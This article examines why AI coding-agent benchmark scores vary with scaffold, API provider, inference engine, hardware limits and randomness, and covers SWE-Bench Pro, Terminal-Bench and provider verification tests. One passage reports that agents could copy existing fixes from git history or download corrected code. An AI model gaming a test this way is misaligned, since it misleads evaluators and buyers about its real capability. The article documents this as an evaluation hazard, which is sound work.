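| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 (%) | CAIS, Codex (%) | Scale Labs, mini-SWE-agent (%) | Vendor's score (%) |
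|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | – | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | – | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | – | 51.6 |

CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 mini with Terminus-2 is 16 points below OpenAI's, and switching to Codex raises the score by 12 points. For nano, the smallest of the three models, Codex closes almost the entire 15-point gap, which is good evidence that OpenAI accurately reported nano's score with its own tool. Nano in Codex scores slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, so a buyer comparing those two scores could conclude that the cheap model was better.

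In the plain scaffold, Opus 4.5 matched the score Anthropic reported for it, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure. A shared scaffold can lower some models' scores more than others, and here it lowered only OpenAI's.

The choice of shared scaffold also changes which model scores higher. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points with Terminus-2 but trails it by 7.2 with mini-SWE-agent. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a swing of more than 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Both evaluators are independent of the two vendors, and each gave both models the same simple tools.

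Differences other than the scaffold may also have affected the scores. CAIS found that agents in command-line scaffolds could copy the existing fix from the git history or download the corrected code from the internet. It hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses, but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still allow this. If Scale Labs' runs did, some of its scores could include copied solutions. Limits on time and the amount of reasoning may also have differed. The published results don't show how much each of these factors mattered, so the two leaderboards don't settle whether GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 ranks higher.

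### One scaffold for all, or the best one for each

Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all its runs because it wants to measure the model rather than the software around it, called the scaffold. It acknowledges that other scaffolds may work better for particular models. Customers don't have to limit a coding model to bash, as mini-SWE-agent does, so a low score may be a poor guide to how well the product works. But Epoch AI warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Customization also makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or more tuning.

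OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) resolves part of this conflict by matching the test setup to the claim the evaluator wants to make. To claim that one system beats another under the same conditions, the evaluator runs a controlled comparison, keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either one shared scaffold (OpenAI calls it a "harness") or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance. To claim that a system can do a certain kind of task at all, the evaluator uses strong elicitation, giving the system the best tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. An evaluator who compares two models, each in its own best scaffold, should label the result a comparison of systems.

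GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. A scaffold without compaction may allow a fair comparison, but it will understate what GPT-5.5 can do. A small token budget can also lower scores. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When that happens, OpenAI recommends reporting the score as a lower bound.

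The standard scaffold in Epoch AI's new version allows a controlled comparison, and the runs with Claude Code and Codex come closer to eliciting the models' best performance.

Vendors' launch tables often meet neither standard. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists four coding scores from the announcements of early September: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. These scores are hard to compare because the vendors tested their own models under different and only partly disclosed conditions, and Google and Meta took their competitors' scores from a public leaderboard. Marie also found that Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta listed the same model at 50.3%. Meta had no obvious reason to flatter a rival, so the gap is more likely to come from differences in the test or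 its settings than from bias.

An evaluator with the budget can test each model both in its vendor's own tool and in a shared one. Scale Labs' *SWE ATLAS*, a test of questions about large codebases, does this for two models. GPT-5.4 scores 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.6 scores 33.3% in Claude Code and 30% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 leads by 7.5 points with the vendors' tools and by 6.3 with the shared one, so its lead on this test doesn't depend on the choice between these setups, unlike its position on SWE-Bench Pro.

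### Should evaluators use Codex?

OpenAI asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to treat Codex as a "common floor" and run at least a baseline test in it, because users are likely to work with the same tool. Evaluators may also use other scaffolds.

The SWE-Bench Pro results support this request. Without the Codex runs, readers of CAIS's study would have seen a 15-point gap for GPT-5.4 nano and could easily have blamed OpenAI for it. According to CAIS, GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, with differences ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

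On SWE-bench Verified, though, Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 scored lower in Codex (76.4%) than in mini-SWE-agent (82.6%). Opus 4.8 also scored lower in Claude Code (85.8%) than in mini-SWE-agent (88.6%). The models may have done less work in the vendors' tools. GPT-5.5 cost $0.65 and took under two minutes per task in Codex, compared with $1.36 and seven minutes in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who used only Codex would have underestimated the model by about six points. OpenAI's request makes sense as a minimum, but a poor Codex result doesn't prove that the model is weak.

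The request also gives OpenAI some influence, because the company develops Codex and can change it between evaluations or tune it for well-known benchmarks. Evaluators can limit this by recording the version they used, also publishing a result from a shared scaffold, and offering other vendors the same opportunity. They still control the tasks, the budget and the scoring, and they can inspect Codex's command-line version because it is open source.

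Using Codex to measure OpenAI's models mainly improves accuracy, but OpenAI also suggests the command-line version of Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. This would probably favor OpenAI's models. Brand and Denain note that developers optimize their models for some scaffolds more than others, and GPT models' results in Codex fit that pattern.

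Evaluators can take advice about elicitation and still check the result themselves. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent comparison of AI agents, tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did much better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, especially after he fixed a few grading errors. The team spent three days validating his results before publishing the correction in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

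## One model, many API providers: when the evaluator tests a faulty copy

An evaluator can choose the scaffold, but the model usually runs on another company's servers. Closed models such as GPT-5.4 are available only from the vendor or its partners. The vendor of an open-weight model publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so any company with enough hardware can run the model and sell access to it. Some open models have fifteen or more API providers, and some of those providers serve a faulty copy.

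Using the vendor's own API as a reference would mean sending private questions to the vendor, and few evaluators can host a large model themselves, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek V4. According to *How far behind are open models*, METR and Epoch AI take care to use third-party providers for their private tests, which may exaggerate the lead of closed models. Provider faults usually lower scores and mostly affect open models, so they bias the comparison in favor of closed models.

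### Epoch AI's experiment

Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and varied only the provider. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (at all three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905. Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider, fewer than usual, to save money. When a call failed, the software retried it up to three times before counting the question as wrong.

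The provider affected the scores of all five models, some much more than others. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of GLM-4.6's scores on 15 providers. Together and Fireworks reached around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud stayed below 40%. Every provider got the same 198 questions, so the standard error of a four-run average is under two points, and chance can't explain a 40-point gap.

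Epoch AI traced the differences to several faults:

| Fault | Providers affected |
|---|---|
| Rejected requests because of rate limits | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off answers, though the model had not reached its token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| A lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
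| An output limit too low for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens on this test | Novita, SiliconFlow, Cerebras and others |
| No effect from the reasoning-effort setting | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter) |
| No answer within ten minutes | A few responses, no provider named |
| Endless repetition of the same text | Rare, no provider named |

Epoch AI left out providers whose output limit was too low for a model, so the full spread is probably wider than its results show.

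OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI called it directly but had two of the faults when the requests went through OpenRouter. Evaluators therefore need to report the route as well as the provider. OpenRouter paid for the runs on its platform, while Epoch AI kept editorial control.

Counting failed calls as wrong answers has a large effect on the score. If a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly and a share *f* of the calls fail, its score is

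(1 − *f*) × *p*.

If failed calls count as wrong answers, a model that would normally score 80% gets 40% when half its calls fail. This is a sensible way to compare providers, because a customer whose request fails gets no answer, but in a comparison of models it would penalise a model for running on a busy server. Epoch AI therefore makes sure no errors remain before it publishes a score on its own leaderboard, except in what it calls pathological cases.

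Retrying only helps when the software detects a failure. A cut-off answer can look like an ordinary reply without a final answer letter, and Epoch AI's grader marks it wrong. When a provider ignores a setting, the problem is even harder to detect because the answers are complete and plausible.

### Ignored settings, compressed weights and broken templates

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how one provider's outdated software lowered a model's score. Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, 32 times per provider. Most providers had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure had 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of its software that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Azure fixed this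 within days, and its median score rose to 93.3%. An evaluator who tested the model on Azure before the fix would have published a "high effort" score that was four questions too low.

The lowest score was 36.7%, from CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A common way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16. This saves memory, but the model may lose accuracy. CompactifAI advertises its compression, but *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some providers may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without saying so. Low precision is not always a fault, though. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, that model uses 4-bit weights by design.

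A provider can also garble the input. A model receives a conversation as one long string, with special markers that show who is speaking, and a chat template specifies how to build that string. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares Kimi K2 running in vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine (the program that runs the weights), with the API of Kimi's developer, Moonshot. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218.

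vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Empty messages in the history also turned into stray fragments of code, and vLLM discarded some tool calls because their labels had a slightly different format. After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that was not available for that request. Moonshot's API includes a filter that prevents such calls, and vLLM had none at the time. Some of the official API's advantage therefore comes from software that isn't part of the published weights.

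The same model can also score differently on different inference engines without any obvious fault. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a reference program, using the same weights, settings and hardware. The largest gap was 16.6 points. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of 1,319 school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

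On GPQA Diamond, the gap between the best and worst engine ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. Much of this could be chance. A tiny numerical difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer then diverges, so each engine in effect produces a fresh run. But Pape and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and most engines then gave the same score in all twelve runs. An evaluator who repeated the test on one of those engines would see no variation and could easily think the score was exact.

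### Reasoning that gets lost between requests

The request format can lower a model's score even when the model is served correctly. The widely used Chat Completions format, designed by OpenAI, has no standard place for the model's earlier reasoning, so when a scaffold resends the conversation in this format, the model has to work out its plan again each time.

MiniMax (2025) tested its model M2 with and without access to its earlier reasoning. On Tau², a version of the customer-service test tau-bench, M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. This is the source of the 23-point difference that Epoch AI attributes to the choice of interface. Without the reasoning, M2's score also fell by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research test, but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax has since added a field for reasoning to its own Chat Completions interface, so evaluators can preserve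 the reasoning in either format if their software sends it back.

OpenAI reports smaller gains from its newer Responses API, which can keep a model's reasoning between requests. *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench in internal tests with the same prompt and setup. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports a 5% improvement for GPT-5 on tau-bench.

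OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set of the benchmark's puzzle games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. But OpenAI both kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, and it gives no separate score for each change.

All these figures come from vendors that were encouraging developers to use their own interfaces. OpenAI's 3% is close to the standard error of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, so it could be partly due to chance. MiniMax's 23 points are much harder to dismiss, and the explanation is plausible. That explanation implies that the format should matter little on GPQA, where each question is a single exchange. Epoch AI's GPQA score for GPT-5 nearly matched OpenAI's, even though Epoch AI lists Chat Completions as its interface for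 OpenAI's models.

### Moonshot's public checker

Moonshot AI published *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test that anyone can run, after complaints that Kimi K2 handled tools badly at some providers. The test sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's API, and what share of its calls have the required format.

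For the first measure, Moonshot uses the F1 score, which here equals

2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (provider's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls).

Even a correct copy doesn't reach 100%, because the model's answers vary from run to run. When Moonshot tested its own API repeatedly, it averaged 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905. It therefore accepts providers above 73% and 80%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

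| Model | Provider | Tool calls | F1 (%) | Calls in valid format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1,958 | reference | 100 |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | at least 73 | 100 |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | at least 73 | 84.6 |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2 | 96.5 |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1 | 83.1 |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100 |
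| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | at least 80 | 72.0 |
| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.5 | 100 |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.6 | 84.5 |

We can work out what went wrong from the F1 formula. Chutes' copy called a tool on about 98% of the requests where Moonshot's did, and on roughly 1,700 where Moonshot's didn't. Nebius' copy missed about 60% of Moonshot's tool calls. NovitaAI's copy scored less than one point below the threshold, which is weak evidence of a fault.

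A provider that serves one model well may serve another badly. All of DeepInfra's calls were valid with K2 0905, but only 86.9% were valid with K2 Thinking. AtlasCloud, which did badly with GLM-4.6 in Epoch AI's experiment, had 95.7% valid calls with K2 Thinking. An evaluator therefore has to check a provider separately for each model.

Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors against its own product. It has published half of the test requests, which lets outsiders check the results but also lets providers tune their systems to pass. The test covers only tool calls, so a provider could pass it and still give worse answers.

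Moonshot broadened the test when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including image tasks, coding and AIME 2025, whose long answers expose memory bugs and compression damage that shorter tests miss. Moonshot had found that wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, caused many of the odd scores users reported. The new version therefore starts by sending forbidden values for these settings, and a provider that silently accepts them fails, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

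### Testing whether an API serves the claimed model

Moonshot's checker works only for Kimi. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a general method. The evaluator runs the published weights on trusted hardware, gives the same prompts to this reference copy and to the API, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A statistical test then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. In the main experiment, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles that the model had to continue.

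The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. It combines three averages:

*D* = (matches within the reference's answers) + (matches within the API's answers) − 2 × (matches between the two).

If both copies are the same, the averages should be about equal and *D* close to zero. Suppose pairs of reference answers match at 12 positions on average, pairs of API answers at 20, and mixed pairs at 11. Then *D* = 12 + 20 − 2 × 11 = 10, which suggests that the API's answers are less varied than they should be. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates *D*. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *D* is at least as large as the original.

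In simulations with compressed and otherwise altered models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 combinations of a Llama model and a provider in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of them, including every model Perplexity served. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and that Together learned of the results only when the paper came out.

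A flag doesn't necessarily mean that benchmark scores will be lower. On a programming test, *D* explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences between copies. A flag also doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that a provider's hidden system prompt can change the model's output enough for such tests to flag an honest provider.

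The method needs the weights, so it can't verify a closed model, although it can detect whether a closed model's API has changed since an earlier date. It also needs a reference copy that runs correctly. Even a correct copy may use different inference software from the provider's, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found could lead to false results. In the same paper, the test's power to detect compression in smaller models was usually close to 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

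A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried an adapted version of Gao's test on 200 requests, 10% of which went to another model. The test never detected the substitution once it was set to tolerate legitimate differences in settings such as temperature and system prompts.

The paper's own method measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and no honest provider had a false-alarm rate above 7%. But with typical user settings, it never detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from the previous version of the model, hosted on the developer's platform.

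This weakness has a fairly small effect on benchmark scores. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a model that scores 20 points lower, the overall score falls by two points. The faults that Epoch AI found lowered scores far more, and simpler checks can catch them.

### Reproduce a known score first

Before running anything new, an evaluator should try to reproduce a well-established score for the same model through the same provider, with the same settings. If the result is too low, the evaluator can rerun the test through the vendor's own API. A normal score there points to a problem with the provider, while another low one suggests a problem with the evaluator's software or settings. Public questions are enough for this, so the evaluator doesn't have to show the vendor any private ones.

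LayerLens, an evaluation company, reports 56.7% in *Kimi K2.6 on AIME 2025* and ranks the model 64th of 140, while Moonshot reports 98.4% averaged over 32 runs. A gap of 12 or 13 questions out of 30 should make an evaluator stop and check the result. The cause is unclear, though a low output limit is one possibility, since Moonshot allows more than 98,000 tokens per answer. Until someone explains the gap, a buyer can learn little about the model from the ranking.

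A successful check can still miss faults that appear only on other kinds of tasks. GPQA, for example, can't reveal broken tool calls or lost reasoning. Even an agent test may not be enough, since M2's small drop on SWE-bench Verified could easily have been mistaken for chance error. The known score should therefore come from a test that resembles the new one in length, number of steps and use of tools.

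The check's result also goes out of date. Azure's score changed within days, and rate limits depend on how busy a provider is, so an evaluator should run the check close to the real test and keep counting failed and empty replies throughout.

New models are the hardest to check, because often the only published score is the vendor's. Testing an older model with well-established scores can show that the evaluator's own software works, but not that the provider serves the new model correctly. If the evaluator keeps changing settings until its result matches the vendor's, the check is no longer independent, because an inflated score would pass too. The evaluator can reduce this risk by fixing the settings and the acceptable gap between its score and the vendor's in advance, and by publishing the first result even if it fails.

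## Terminal-Bench: how much hardware and chance move a ranking

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, in fields such as software engineering, machine learning and security. One task is to speed up a slow database query, and another is to install Windows 3.11. Epoch AI explains that each task comes with a written instruction, a container (an isolated virtual computer with its own files and programs) and a script that tests the result. The task's author also sets limits on memory, processor cores and time.

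*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presents version 2.0 as harder and better checked than the first. One of the old tasks involved downloading from YouTube, and a working solution could fail the next day because YouTube kept changing its bot defences. Epoch AI copies its Terminal-Bench scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard rather than running the tests itself.

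### The same model on a bigger machine

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) attributes the mismatch to how the company's servers enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount the task specified, so even a brief spike in memory use ended the attempt. The leaderboard's hosting service allowed such spikes.

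Anthropic then tested one Claude model under six resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks each time. The settings ranged from strict enforcement of the specified amounts (1x) to no limit at all. Anthropic reports error rates for three of them and gives only the differences between scores:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
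| 3x | 2.1% | about +2 points (*p* = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly rose, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes explains at most 1.6 points of that increase, even if every rescued attempt succeeded. The rest must come from chance or from agents solving tasks that they would have failed under the tighter limit. Anthropic concludes that the extra resources had made the test easier.

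In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard Python data science packages, which under a tight memory limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The choice of limit therefore affects whether the test favors lean solutions or agents that rely on heavy tools. Both are reasonable things to test, but scores obtained under different limits shouldn't be ranked together.

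The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With five times the memory, the score on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

Time limits can matter even more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on a later version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, mostly because Terminus-2 made the model slower rather than less capable. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

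When tasks have a time limit, the score also depends on how quickly the API responds. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though they never measured the effect. A vendor can reserve hardware for its tests, which an outside evaluator can't easily do.

### The same agent, ten times

Scores vary even when the hardware and limits stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

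Scores varied between runs even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token and every run should be identical. Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold, and none of the six model-scaffold pairs varied less at temperature 0 than at its usual temperature. Choosing temperature 0 to make a test repeatable can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

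Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks. Pape and colleagues kept the conditions fixed in their tests, which probably explains why most engines gave repeatable scores.

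A small early difference between runs can decide whether an agent succeeds. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B began a Django task with the same 93 tokens. In one run, it then planned to search for a particular class, and in the other, to check the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted the new code where it broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

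Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a given difference between two agents. For a standard deviation *σ* between runs and a true difference *Δ*, the number of runs per agent is

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*)².

The two constants correspond to a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. With *σ* = 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. The best of the three models solved about 64% of the tasks, so stronger models may vary by a different amount. The calculation also covers only these 500 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same agent would win on another 500.

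### What 89 tasks can show

Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so chance matters more. On the official leaderboard for version 2.1, Terminal-Bench lists Claude Opus 4.7 in Terminus-2 at 66.1% ± 2.7, based on five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. For a single attempt at each task, the standard error would be

√(0.661 × 0.339/89) ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 points.

This includes both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. The leaderboard's margin is smaller partly because, as Wang points out, Terminal-Bench's measure of noise ignores the choice of tasks. If ±2.7 is a 95% margin, the standard error from run-to-run variation is about 1.38 points. Multiplying its square by the 445 attempts gives a variance of 0.0138² × 445 ≈ 0.085 within tasks. The total variance is 0.661 × 0.339 ≈ 0.224, which leaves about 0.14 for differences between tasks. With *K* runs, the standard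 error is therefore

√((0.14 + 0.085/*K*)/89).

Five runs reduce it from 5.0 to 4.2 points, but even unlimited runs would only bring it down to 4.0.

Pairing the results task by task, as in the GPQA example, helps much more when comparing two agents. By Wang's rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score, here 0.224 for single attempts. Run-to-run variation in the two models accounts for 2 × 0.085 of this, leaving about 0.055 for the choice of tasks. The table shows how large a gap between two such agents would have to be to reach significance:

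| Runs per task | Standard error of one score (points) | Significant gap, unpaired (points) | Significant gap, paired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 11.0 | 4.9 |

Five paired runs are clearly worthwhile, but further runs add little. The remaining 4.9 points are due to the choice of tasks, since a different set of 89 might suit the other agent better. Reducing the threshold to 2 points would take more than 500 tasks, even with unlimited runs. Repeating and pairing runs also don't remove the effect of a memory limit or a faulty test.

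In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (autumn 2026), additional training raised the number of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks a model solved from 60 to 73 of 89, a gain of almost 15 points with an unpaired 95% interval of 1.8 to 26.8. *Mid-Harness* (autumn 2026) used a paired comparison on 98 terminal tasks with three runs each and found a gain of 4.8 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 10.2. This interval is less than half as wide but still includes zero.

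Five runs are enough to establish a gap of about 4 points on these 89 tasks. The leaderboard's margins support a claim about these tasks alone, but a buyer usually wants to know how an agent will do on other work.

### Ties at the top

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, compared the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using the results of individual attempts. None of the 45 pairs differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also compared 26 agents on the public leaderboard. When they treated the tasks as a sample, 24 of the 25 pairs of agents with adjacent ranks were too close to tell apart. Only 23% of all 325 pairs were that close, so the leaderboard is much better at separating agents that are far apart.

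Dong and colleagues recommend replacing ranks with tiers. An agent starts a new tier only if it is significantly worse than the top agent in the tier above. By this rule, the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 form a single tier, so a buyer can choose among them by cost. The median cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 for the four agents with known prices.

Solution quality can also separate models with the same score. Some tests measure a quantity such as running time but report only whether it met a threshold. When Dong and colleagues reran a task that involved speeding up a financial calculation, three models passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two.

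Ties leave room for vendors to disagree about who is ahead. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the table compares with the official leaderboard:

| Source of the scores | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 88.0 | 83.4 |
| Anthropic | about 81 | 84.3 |
| Official leaderboard | 83.4 | 83.1 |

Each vendor reports a higher score for its own model, while the two are nearly tied on the official leaderboard. At scores this high, five paired runs could confirm only a gap of about 5 points or more, so none of the three comparisons establishes which model is better. Some of the disagreement arises because Anthropic ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, while the leaderboard used Codex. The leaderboard's score for GPT-5.5 is still 4.6 points below OpenAI's. If OpenAI also averaged several runs, that gap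 is larger than chance would normally produce, and differences in hardware, time limits or reasoning effort are more likely explanations.

### Repairing 28 tasks

Buchanan and colleagues also audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. In their workflow, AI agents collect bug reports and records of earlier attempts, look for defects, rerun the reference solution and propose repairs. The benchmark's maintainers then decide which to accept. The audit found defects in 28 tasks, counting defects that users had already reported.

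In 16 of these tasks, the instructions and the test didn't match. Twelve had problems caused by changes outside the benchmark, such as to a software package or a website, and eight had unsuitable resources or settings. Some tasks had more than one defect. Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May.

Repairing one programming task's test raised the average pass rate from 5% to 80%, because the old test had rejected valid solutions. On another task, the rate fell from 53% to 37% because the broken test had accepted wrong answers. When the researchers ran 19 agents on both versions of the benchmark, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, about 12 points, and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost ground, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and they could rarely solve them.

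The ranking changed much less than the scores. Its Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement between two rankings, was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. Without ties, the correlation for *n* agents is

1 − 6 × Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places each agent moved. For 19 agents, 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to 48. The typical move was therefore √(48/19) ≈ 1.6 places. The correlation is high because the agents ranged from below 40% to much higher scores, so small moves between neighbours hardly affect it. The two versions also share 61 unchanged tasks. Some of the moves may have nothing to do with the repairs, since rerunning the agents on the old version would also have reordered close neighbours.

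A ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores behind it, as long as the agents are far enough apart. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives some support for this. In its separate runs with the Terminus-2 scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 73.2%, Opus 4.8 70.0% and Opus 4.7 68.5%. The official leaderboard for version 2.1 lists the three in the same order with the same scaffold, at 78.2%, 74.6% and 66.1%. But the gap between the two Claude models is 1.5 points in Vals AI's runs and 8.5 on the official leaderboard, so a reader who trusts the order could still badly misjudge how much better the newer model is.

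The repairs to Terminal-Bench applied to every agent. The high correlation is therefore little evidence that a ranking would stay the same if a problem lowered only one company's scores, as the choice of scaffold did on SWE-Bench Pro.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits

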